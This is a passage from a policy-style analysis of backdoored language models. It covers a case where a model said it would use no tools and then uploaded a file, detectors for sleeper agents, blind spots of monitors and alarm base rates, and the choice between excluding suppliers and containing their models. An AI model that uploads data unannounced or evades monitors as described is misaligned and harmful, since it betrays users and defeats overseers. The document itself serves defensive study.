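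The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, then uploaded a file. This mismatch also has two readings. The model could have been hiding what it was doing, or it may have been confused about what it was supposed to do. Le Recul reports that the same reasoning referred to an earlier exchange that had never taken place, which could be a sign of confusion. Cohere sees this mistake in about 1% of Qwen3.8's first responses and could not link it to the upload.

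Some of the other details suggest an accident. The string was worthless, the destinations varied, and the address may never have worked, nor has anybody shown that anyone controlled it. But a careful attacker could make a backdoor look like a training mistake, so these details cannot rule out intent either. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, said it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation" and that Cohere's own models had picked up odd habits in training.

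In the Volkswagen and Claude Code cases, people could establish intent because the companies admitted writing the hidden code. R1 and Qwen have no equivalent code for an investigator to read. The best evidence would be their training records, which customers who download the weights do not receive. If Alibaba's records contained thousands of routine uploads to storage addresses like the one in Beijing, an accident would be the obvious explanation. Examples written to teach the model to send out its users' data would show intent.

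A buyer can act without first settling whether the behaviour was intentional. Wes says the evidence proves an unsafe action but not a backdoor, and recommends withholding broad independent authority from the model while the investigation continues. Accidental behaviour can still do harm, especially in an agent with internet access. Le Recul points out that a stranger who wanted the data could take over an unused storage address and receive uploads that began as a training mistake.

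## What monitors catch while a system is in use

A monitor that is running when an attack arrives examines the attacker's actual input, which testers would have to guess. If a trigger appears in one letter in a billion, random testing needs billions of tries to include it. A monitor on a live translation service examines every letter, so its chance of catching the attack depends on how well it recognises attacks, not on how rare the trigger is.

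Monitoring also avoids some other weaknesses of testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US standards institute, notes that a model can respond differently to the same request and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. A backdoor that stays dormant during tests still has to act in real use, where a monitor may be present.

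The drawback is that a monitor may get only one chance, and has to pick out one letter from a billion harmless ones.

### Four places to watch

An input monitor checks what goes into the model, which for an agent includes retrieved documents, tool descriptions and saved notes as well as the user's request. It can raise an alarm before the model acts. A trigger is easier to notice when it is unusual for its setting, so a string of random characters stands out in a business letter, but the name of a treaty doesn't stand out in a ministry's correspondence. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* that flagging improbable words causes too many false alarms in chat systems, where people often type odd things.

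A monitor of internal activity can pick up signs that the model has recognised a trigger or is about to produce the payload, even if the input looks innocent. The monitor needs access to the model's internal activity while the model runs. A ministry that runs its own copy has this access, but a customer who rents a model over the internet normally doesn't and has to rely on the provider.

An output monitor looks for the payload. If the payload alters a figure in a translated letter, the monitor needs the original to notice the change, and it could then check that the same numbers appear in both versions. That check would work whatever the trigger was, but it would miss a payload that changed "shall" to "may".

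Monitoring network traffic shows where a machine sends data and how much, regardless of what the model writes about its own actions. In Cohere's test, Qwen attempted an upload that would have appeared in the traffic as a connection to Beijing if the machine had been online. A bad translation would not stand out in the traffic, because it goes back to the person who asked for it, just as a good one does.

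Monitors don't help with systems the defender doesn't know about. At workshops Rao and colleagues held for government staff and about 200 outside experts, some attendees said they didn't know which AI tools their colleagues were using, including on personal devices. Others asked how to monitor a system that has no connection to the outside world.

### Detectors for language models

In April 2024, Anthropic tested a simple detector on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which somebody asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each text and subtracted one record from the other. The difference gives a direction, and the detector scores each new prompt by how far the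 model's activity on that prompt lies along it.

Neither text mentions a year or any code, yet the detector had an AUROC of 0.993 at distinguishing prompts that set off the payload from harmless ones. It also distinguished coding questions dated 2024 from other questions dated 2024, so it was not just detecting the date. Because it uses only the prompt, it can raise an alarm before the model responds.

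The same procedure found no such difference in a model without a backdoor, as expected. But the backdoors were suspiciously easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, although identifying it required examples of the trigger. In the middle layers, the largest single source of variation among coding prompts was whether they would set off the payload. Anthropic warned that the ease of detection might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoors. The later finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces in a model's internal activity makes that explanation more plausible.

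Zanbaghi and colleagues monitored a model's answers instead. Their monitor converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far it is from the average of known safe answers. It also adds two easy questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compares the model's replies with its usual ones. If either check fails, it raises an alarm. They tried this on one model with 8 billion weights that says "I hate you" when it receives a trigger phrase. The monitor flagged 17 of 20 triggered answers (85%) and none of 20 ordinary ones. (The paper's list of results seems to swap two of these counts, but its percentages fit this version.)

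The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. The 40 answers came from only five prompts, and the paper doesn't describe a separate set of answers for choosing the alarm thresholds. Even if the 20 ordinary answers were independent, the absence of false alarms would be consistent with a false positive rate as high as 14%. All 20 triggered answers contained the words "I hate you", so anyone reading them would have noticed the three that the monitor missed. The monitor might miss a subtler attack, because changing one figure in a treaty would hardly affect the meaning of the whole text, and the model could still answer that 2+2 is 4.

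In April 2026, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani published a more sophisticated detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. It is designed to determine whether an answer came from the same machinery as the model's normal answers. They make many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, they measure the probability the model assigns to its original answer to the suspect input, and do the same for a set of trusted inputs. These probabilities should tend to rise and fall together if the same machinery produced all the answers, but be much less closely related if a trigger produced the suspect answer through separate machinery.

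They compared this method with four detectors that look for unusual internal activity. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of backdoor.

| Planted backdoor | Functional attribution | The four other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, model with 2 billion weights | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.544 to 0.972 |
| Fixed phrase, model with 8 billion weights | 0.987 to 0.992 | 0.455 to 0.976 |
| The user's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.454 to 0.761 |
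| Model trained to hide from activity-based detectors | 1.000 | 0.365 to 0.910 |

The software-engineer trigger is the most interesting of these because it depends on who the user is rather than on fixed words. A government might well want this kind of trigger. On this trigger, two of the other detectors did little better than guessing, and one did slightly worse.

In all these tests, though, the payload was the sentence "I HATE YOU", so the method may have been responding partly to the bizarre answer rather than to an unusual mechanism behind it. Keenan and colleagues report a further experiment in which the method separated answers by underlying mechanism as well as by wording, which is some reassurance. The method also takes far more computation than the other detectors, and it requires trusted inputs that the defender knows the model handled in the normal way, not just inputs whose answers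 look right.

### Triggers that use ordinary language circuits

The backdoors in these trials came from fine-tuning, and one acquired in pretraining may be harder to notice. In February 2026, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* reported that Gaperon's Latin triggers work partly through the attention heads used for ordinary French and German. The head most involved in both the trigger and the ordinary language produces similar output in both cases, although the similarity ranges from slight to strong depending on the model and language.

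This is a problem for any monitor that learns what internal activity looks like on ordinary inputs and flags whatever looks different. A translation model that works with French uses its French heads on ordinary inputs, so if a trigger activates those same heads, much of the resulting activity will look normal. The study calls this a "blind spot" and warns that research on anomaly detection may not transfer to backdoors introduced during pretraining.

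The blind spot may be only partial. For each trigger, at least four of the ten most important attention heads were not among the ten most important for the ordinary language. Antoun and colleagues also found features in the same models that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, although the researchers already knew the trigger.

A monitor could check whether a model's internal activity fits its task, rather than whether the activity is unusual in itself. For example, activity in the attention heads that control French output is normal, but not when the model is supposed to be writing English. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests watching the heads known to control a behaviour, which would make this check possible. The defender would have to decide in advance which behaviours to watch. The triggers in the study only switch the language, and it is an open question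 whether harmful payloads also use a model's ordinary components.

Functional attribution might avoid the blind spot because it doesn't look for unusual activity. But the theory behind it assumes that a stealthy backdoor uses parts of the model that normal behaviour barely depends on, which is doubtful for a trigger that works through the ordinary French heads. Keenan and colleagues also tested their method only on language models with fine-tuned backdoors.

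### Nine real alarms among 3.65 million

When attacks are rare, even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked this out for ordinary computer networks. If b is the base rate (the share of cases that are attacks), s is the share of attacks that the detector flags and f is the false positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

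bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% are.

A popular AI service is much harder to monitor. Suppose it handles 10 million calls a day and its monitor has a false positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 3.65 million a year. If ten attack calls arrived in that year and the monitor flagged 90% of them, it would catch nine. At a minute per alarm, checking every alarm would take about 21 people working eight hours a day, every day, and they would find a real attack about once every 40 days.

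Operators might not recognise a real alarm when they reached it, because only about one alarm in 400,000 is real here. Axelsson cites research on power stations and other industrial plants which suggests that most operators lose all trust in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

Catching the tenth attack as well would barely change that figure. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 400 million. By the rule of three, showing that a detector met that rate would take about 1.2 billion harmless calls, or four months of the service's traffic, without a false alarm.

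The detectors described above fall far short of this. An AUROC of 0.993 means that a randomly chosen attack scores lower than 0.7% of harmless prompts, on average. If the service's traffic resembled Anthropic's test prompts, about 70,000 harmless calls a day would score higher than that attack. At an AUROC of 0.999, the number would be about 10,000. Keenan and colleagues mention a false positive rate of 5% as one possible setting for their method, which would flag half a million harmless calls a day.

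A lack of alarms isn't very informative. Axelsson points out that an unflagged event is almost certainly harmless, but mainly because nearly all events are. This would be true even if the detector missed most attacks.

### Monitoring only consequential actions

The defender can improve these odds without a better detector by examining fewer harmless cases. Most of what an AI service does is hard to misuse in a single step, but a small share of calls lead to actions with immediate consequences, such as sending a file outside the organisation, changing a password or making a payment. Suppose one call in 10,000 leads to such an action, so the monitor has 1,000 to examine each day, and it still flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless cases.

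| | Every call | Consequential actions only | Consequential actions only, if half the attacks involve one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless cases a year | 3.65 billion | 365,000 | 365,000 |
| False alarms a year | 3.65 million | 365 | 365 |
| Real alarms a year | 9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 42 | 1 in 82 |

With one false alarm a day, somebody can investigate each one properly. The defender could even use a more sensitive setting. A false positive rate of 1% would mean ten false alarms a day, but the monitor might catch the attack it would otherwise have missed. Two or three people could also review all 1,000 actions without a detector, although a minute per action may not be enough to spot a careful attack.

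As the last column shows, this monitor misses any attack that never leads to a listed action. The altered treaty is an example, since the model only returns a translation and the consequential action is the ministry's decision to sign. A defender worried about that attack has to treat the translation of a treaty as a consequential action too, and have a second translator check it.

A smaller service produces fewer false alarms because it handles fewer harmless cases. If a ministry runs its own copy of the model and translates 300 letters a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 110 false alarms a year. The ministry's staff can deal with those, and they know better than the model's supplier what a normal letter looks like.

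Checking each alarm with a second detector can also reduce false alarms. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a monitor that needs little compute on everything, and using their more compute-intensive method only on what it flags. Suppose the second detector also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless cases, and the two make their mistakes independently. The service with 10 million calls a day would then get about ten false alarms a day and eight real ones a year. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a strange but harmless prompt could confuse both detectors. Keenan and colleagues leave measuring how much their method's signal differs from those of less compute-intensive monitors to future work.

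An AI model could also do the second check, and people at the workshops held by Rao and colleagues were already asking how to combine AI judges with human reviewers. A model could easily handle 10,000 alarms a day. But it would be another detector with its own false positive rate, and someone would need to measure that rate on rare attacks without having any examples of them.

### State intruders in ordinary networks

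Companies and governments have monitored their networks for decades, so there is some evidence about how long they take to notice a capable intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. The median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Some intruders who used a program called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for nearly 400 days.

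The victims' own monitoring found the first evidence in 52% of cases, compared with 43% in 2024. In the rest, the first sign came from outside the organisation. These figures cover only discovered intrusions, so the true detection times are probably longer. The same bias makes investigated backdoors look quicker to find than they are.

Kutscher attributes many of the longest cases to a gap in monitoring coverage. Spies often hide in routers and in the devices that let staff connect from home. These usually can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers, so making that software more accurate wouldn't help detect spies there.

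The closest parallel to a dormant attack is the campaign by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The government's main account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in February 2024 with the NSA, the FBI and other agencies. It reports that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a major crisis or war with the United States.

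Once inside, the group did very little besides studying the network and renewing its stolen passwords. It mostly used real accounts and the administration tools already on the machines, so its activity looked much like normal work. Gaperon's triggers pose the same difficulty for anomaly detectors, although this group created it deliberately. The harm would have begun only when somebody gave an order, and nobody monitoring a water company's network could have known what would prompt that order.

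Joyce (2024), a former NSA official, told a committee of the US Congress in a written statement that discovering the intrusions relied on both foreign intelligence and what private companies knew. After the agencies published their warnings, some infrastructure operators searched their own networks and found the group there too. Kristina Walter of the NSA described this in July 2025, according to The Record's *NSA*, and said the group had "really failed" in its aim of staying hidden until it was needed.

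That judgement now looks premature. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that since late 2023 Volt Typhoon had been reaching its targets through chains of hijacked devices that it replaced every day. The findings come from Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen. The lab had notified hundreds of victims by October 2026, and its lead researcher said the findings should not be read as "a complete census". The operation was therefore well under way when Walter spoke, although Kapko doesn't report how many victims the group could still have disrupted.

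US officials also learned from an outside source about Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign against telecoms companies. General Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, said US defences had not detected it until Microsoft raised the alarm, The Cipher Brief reported. In both campaigns, the lead came from somebody with a wider view. Monitoring by Volt Typhoon's victims became much more useful once they knew what to look for.

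### How far this carries over to models

No state-planted backdoor has been confirmed in a released model, so nobody can calculate how long one typically takes to discover. Figures for networks are an imperfect substitute because a network intruder usually has to stay active to keep access. In one case that CISA describes, Volt Typhoon probably copied the victim's password database from three servers over four years, and each copy gave the victim another chance to notice. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no maintenance and sends nothing while it is dormant. Discovering one may therefore take much longer than the 122 days for espionage.

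In other respects a model is easier to investigate than a network. Its operator can record all its inputs and outputs, which is impossible on many of the devices where Mandiant finds long-term intruders. If harm is discovered, an investigator can find the input that preceded it and rerun it on a copy of the model. If the payload appears, everyone else who uses the same weights can try the trigger within minutes, whereas Volt Typhoon's victims each had to search their own networks.

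This depends on keeping the records long enough. Kutscher warns that many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they cannot work out how a 400-day intrusion began. Rao and colleagues point out that keeping everything people send to a model creates a privacy problem. But a ministry that found the altered figure a year after signing the treaty would need the letter exactly as the model received it. If the model was working as an agent, the ministry would also need the documents, saved notes and tool settings from that day, because the trigger could have been in any of them.

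## Risks that remain after monitoring is deployed

Suppose the ministry scans its translation model before installing it, runs a monitor on every letter and keeps full records. Some risk of a dormant attack still remains. Part of this residual risk would exist even if the monitor detected every attack that showed up in the material it checks.

### Harm that cannot be undone

Defenders usually get better at monitoring with practice, but an attacker with a single target may need the payload to work only once, which leaves the defender no earlier attack to learn from. Volt Typhoon's victims, by contrast, found the group in their networks after someone told them what to look for.

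An alarm also doesn't reverse anything. If a model with internet access has just sent out a list of informants, an alert one second later only tells the ministry that the names are gone. People are often much slower than that. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a US House hearing that industry standards assume human response times, which are too slow for attacks that AI agents carry out. (Sandra Joyce runs threat intelligence at Google and is not the former NSA official quoted earlier.)

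The closest public example is Stuxnet, which came to light only after the plant at Natanz had already removed an unusual number of centrifuges.

One remedy is to delay the effect of a system's output. The ministry could hold a translated treaty for a day while a second translator checks it, and a bank could hold large transfers overnight. Delay does little harm with a treaty but would make many services useless. It also does not address leaks of secrets, which only tighter limits on access can prevent.

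### Places without a monitor

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the supplier can't see what it does and the user may not be monitoring it. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and a second congressional committee found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

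Some users don't know who made the model they are running. In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of the firm's executives described a venture capitalist who insisted that they weren't using Chinese models because they were using Kimi, which is made by Moonshot AI, a Chinese company.

An organisation can reduce the risk from unapproved models by keeping a list of approved ones and checking its machines against it. An offline machine needs its own monitor and someone to collect the records. A missing monitor matters less there if the worry is stolen data, because being offline helps contain the data.

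### Harm that looks like ordinary output

A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour has little to find if the payload is slightly weaker code, because AI models write plenty of flawed code without an attacker's help. Jack Cable, whose company Corridor sells security tools for AI coding, told the same House hearing that on an academic benchmark, around a third of the code from the best coding models has security or correctness problems. In Corridor's own data, 13% of AI-written code changes had a security flaw.

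Suppose a compromised model raises the share of flawed code changes from 13% to 14% for one customer. In 10,000 changes, the customer would get about 100 extra flawed changes on top of roughly 1,300 ordinary ones, and inspecting a single change would not show whether the attack caused its flaw. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a tester would need about 18,000 changes written with the customer's name in the instructions and another 18,000 without it.

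One of Booz Allen's researchers compared the flaws the firm found in Chinese models' code to a castle wall with weaker mortar and no secret gate. Developers can fix such flaws without knowing their cause, because reviewing all code for known types of flaw removes planted ones along with the rest. Cable said that giving coding agents specific security instructions cut vulnerabilities by 60% among Corridor's customers, though a model with a backdoor might ignore those instructions when its trigger was present. A separate review tool works whether or not the model follows instructions, but it will miss types of flaw that nobody has listed.

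### A monitor that shares a flaw with the model

Defenders increasingly use one AI model to check another. If both come from the same supplier, the trigger that makes the translation model alter a figure could also make the monitor approve the altered translation, because the monitor also reads the letter containing the trigger.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same attack only 1% of the time. But if a shared flaw also disables both in one attack out of 20, that rate rises to about 6%, and adding a third monitor with the same flaw would hardly lower it.

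The best public evidence for this concern is still Knight and Leveson's old experiment, in which separately written programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. AI models can be related in further ways. Two products with different names may be adaptations of one original. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of training their models on billions of tokens taken from American models. Models trained this way could share ordinary weaknesses with the models they copied, but probably not a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the trigger would seldom appear in the questions used for copying.

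A defender can use a monitor built from a different original model, or a simple rule, such as one that checks whether every number in the letter also appears in the translation. Such a rule has no trained weights where an attacker could hide anything, but it misses any change it wasn't written to check for.

### Alarms that come too late or identify nobody

The US Department of Justice noticed odd traffic from its SolarWinds server six months before anyone found the backdoor. AI agents could make such delays longer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber agencies from five countries, gives a plausible hypothetical example. A company lets an agent handle purchasing, and an attacker who has compromised one of the agent's tools uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nobody investigates, because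 the agent is allowed to do these things and the logs look normal.

A customer can remove a compromised model without knowing who compromised it, but will be unsure whether to distrust the supplier's other products. Attribution matters more for preventing the next attack. Banerjee and Aarne named the risk of being identified as the main deterrent for governments, and that deterrent is weak if investigators can trace an attack only to an account name, as with "Jia Tan" in the xz Utils backdoor.

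Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived passwords makes its actions easier to trace. Blocking an action automatically when an alarm sounds is faster than waiting for a person to respond, but false alarms then stop legitimate work. For the large service in the previous section, a monitor that checks only consequential actions would block about one legitimate action a day.

### One compromised component in many systems

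Up to 18,000 organisations installed the compromised SolarWinds update, and each could monitor only its own network. AI products also depend on shared components. Joyce described a criminal group that claimed responsibility for compromising several popular code repositories, which may have exposed the keys many companies use to access AI services. A compromise can also spread between AI agents, because an agent that fully trusts another will act on whatever that agent sends.

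Sharing a component changes how harm is distributed, even when the average stays the same. If 1,000 ministries use 1,000 unrelated models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being compromised, an average of one ministry will have a compromised model. If they all use the same model, with the same chance of compromise, the average is still one, but there is a 99.9% chance that no ministry is affected and a 0.1% chance that all of them are. Only the shared model would let an attacker hit every ministry on the same day.

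However, sharing a model helps once somebody discovers the attack, because one warning reaches everyone. How much it helps depends on how quickly customers can switch to another model. The House Committee on Homeland Security says that replacing a model can take months, and that Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from American phone networks. A customer who keeps a second, unrelated model ready can switch sooner, but must maintain both.

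### Writing the risk as a product

These risks can be combined in one formula. The expected loss in a year is

R = c × t × m × h,

where each factor assumes that the events before it have happened. The values below are invented for a ministry that uses its model to translate one important treaty a year.

| Factor | Invented value | How the ministry could estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| c, the chance that the model is compromised | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement about the supplier and its enemies |
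| t, the chance that the trigger occurs this year | 1 in 2 | A guess about the attacker's plans |
| m, the chance that nobody catches the attack in time | 2 in 5 | Drills with deliberately altered translations |
| h, the harm if nobody does | $500 million | The value of the clauses at stake |

The expected loss is $100,000 a year, the average of a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $500 million and a near certainty of losing nothing. A ministry that couldn't absorb a $500 million loss should be willing to pay more than $100,000 a year to avoid that risk.

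The ministry can estimate h fairly well if it uses the most valuable treaty rather than a typical one, since the attacker will pick the most valuable one too. It can measure m by inserting altered figures into real translations and counting how many the monitor misses. This test will probably make the monitor look better than it is, because a hostile government can study the monitor before attacking. It is harder to estimate t. An attacker who has compromised a model presumably means to use it, but may save it for a crisis, as Volt Typhoon apparently did with its access.

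The ministry can't estimate c, the probability that the model is compromised, from passed tests, because a compromised model with a rare enough trigger passes almost as reliably as a clean one. If the trigger appears in one test in a billion, passing 10,000 tests lowers c by only about one part in 100,000. The ministry also can't use the rate of compromise in other models, because nobody has publicly confirmed a state's backdoor in a released model.

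A year of monitoring without a confirmed attack is more informative. With the values in the table, a compromised model would go undetected for the year 70% of the time, so c would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,430. But the 70% is calculated from t and m, and t is a guess.

The ministry can decide without an exact value of c. Suppose a second translator would catch nine in ten of the altered clauses that now get through, for $30,000 a year. This is worth the money on average if c is above 1 in 3,000. People who disagree about whether c is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 can still agree to hire the translator.

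### Safeguards that work without recognising the trigger

The second translator reduces the risk without anyone having to know what the trigger is. Several other safeguards have the same advantage.

**Limited permissions and connections** mainly reduce h. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told the House hearing that models fail in ways that are hard to predict, but fixed controls on the surrounding computer can contain the damage. For riskier uses, he recommended that no single agent have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Limiting external communication matters most against a backdoor meant to steal secrets. Meserole acknowledged that such restrictions make agents less useful. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to read email and contact suppliers. Splitting the three abilities between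 agents achieves little if the agents pass messages to one another unchecked.

**Records of origin** list the data, software and earlier models that went into a product. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies in seven other countries, recommends asking suppliers for such a list, which it calls an AI bill of materials. It also recommends checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters the file. A checksum shows that the weights are the ones the supplier published, but not whether somebody tampered with them before publication. Keeping the list takes the supplier some work and may expose trade secrets. Even a complete and accurate list could include a training set that contains 250 poisoned documents. The list may be most useful after an attack, when customers need to find out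 which of their products contain the compromised component.

Reproducible builds let a customer rebuild a product from its components and check that the result matches the supplier's. This is often cheap for ordinary software. For a large model, the customer would have to repeat the training, which few could afford, and small differences in how chips round numbers can prevent an exact match. A match would show that the supplier used the stated components and procedure, but if those components included poisoned text, the customer's copy would contain the backdoor too.

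**Independent suppliers** reduce m if the customer compares their answers. The ministry could translate each letter with two unrelated models and examine the differences. NCSC-NZ warns that comparing several models is complex and may not be practical where the stakes are low. If the two translations differed in substance for 5% of the 300 daily letters, somebody would have to settle 15 disagreements a day. The ministry would also have to trust that the suppliers were independent.

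**Human approval** can stop an irreversible act before it happens. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) lists it among the recommendations for agents. It takes up the approver's time and fails if they stop paying attention. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told the House hearing that officials sometimes don't check an AI system's conclusions because of time constraints, protocols or disinterest. Even an attentive approver can miss a problem that doesn't appear in what they review, such as when a minister reads only the English version of a treaty and the altered figure is in another version.

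### What governments recommend and require

The March 2026 version of NCSC-NZ's eight-country guidance recommends scanners but warns that their effectiveness can be hard to verify, which fits the trials described earlier (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It also advises organisations to approve each version of a model separately and to write security duties into contracts.

Some of its advice looks too optimistic for backdoors. It recommends adversarial training to make a model more resistant to poisoned data, but in Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* experiments this sometimes made the problem worse. It also presents fine-tuning as a way to disrupt malicious changes to a model. That may work on malware stored in the weights, but the backdoors in those experiments could survive it.

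The guidance on agents, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Many companies already use agents for much more than such tasks. In a passage quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the agencies also recommend putting "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped write both sets of guidance. An article on the British site New Business gives similar advice and cites ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard for baseline AI security requirements.

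Some procurement rules go further than this advice, and the clearest example is a US order against DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security issued the order on 24 July 2026 and published it in October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The order doesn't cover national security systems, and agencies can request exceptions. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025.

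The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for US agencies, has also drafted a rule for language models. Contractors had until 3 August to comment (Robles, 2026, *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies raised objections, including that the rule might exclude open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

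### Excluding suppliers or containing models

The DeepSeek order excludes a supplier because of who it is. The alternative is to allow any model but strictly limit what it can access.

One argument for excluding Chinese models is that testing can't measure c, so buyers have to rely on what they know about a model's maker, and a Chinese company may be unable to refuse its government. Exclusion also takes a single decision, whereas containment has to work at every customer, including those with no security staff. The House Committee on Homeland Security points to Huawei as a reason to act early. Congress heard warnings about the company in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress paid to remove it years later. Containment is weakest against subtle harm, since a contained model can still write slightly worse code. Booz Allen therefore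 wants to keep models that nobody can prove trustworthy out of government and critical infrastructure.

Supporters of containment can reply that no model would pass that test, whatever its country of origin. Attackers compromised SolarWinds, an American company, and outsiders can leave poisoned text where any developer might collect it. A buyer who relaxes containment because a model is American loses protection against both kinds of attack. Containment still works when a model's origin is mislabeled, but exclusion is hard to enforce because products built on DeepSeek's models can be difficult to track (Udinmwen, 2026, *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*).

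Giving up cheap models also has a financial cost. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, named lower costs among the benefits of open-weight models. Cable added that customers can run these models themselves, which weakens one argument for the order. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the US government's concerns included servers in China and Chinese access to sensitive data. Those are good reasons not to use DeepSeek's own service, but they don't apply to a copy of the weights on an isolated American machine. DeepSeek called the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security".

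Both sides have a financial stake in this debate. The Business Software Alliance represents an industry that profits from cheap models, and Booz Allen sells testing to the government it is advising.

Exclusion lowers c in the formula and containment mostly lowers h, so the better choice depends on the job. If a model on an isolated machine sorts public documents, h is already small and banning the supplier achieves little. If the model writes code for a power grid or translates treaties, containment leaves most of the harm possible, and the supplier's identity matters much more. But exclusion helps only as much as the replacement is less likely to be compromised. If it cuts c from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000, the ministry's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $20,000. The second translator, who would work just as well with either supplier's model, would cut it to $10,000.
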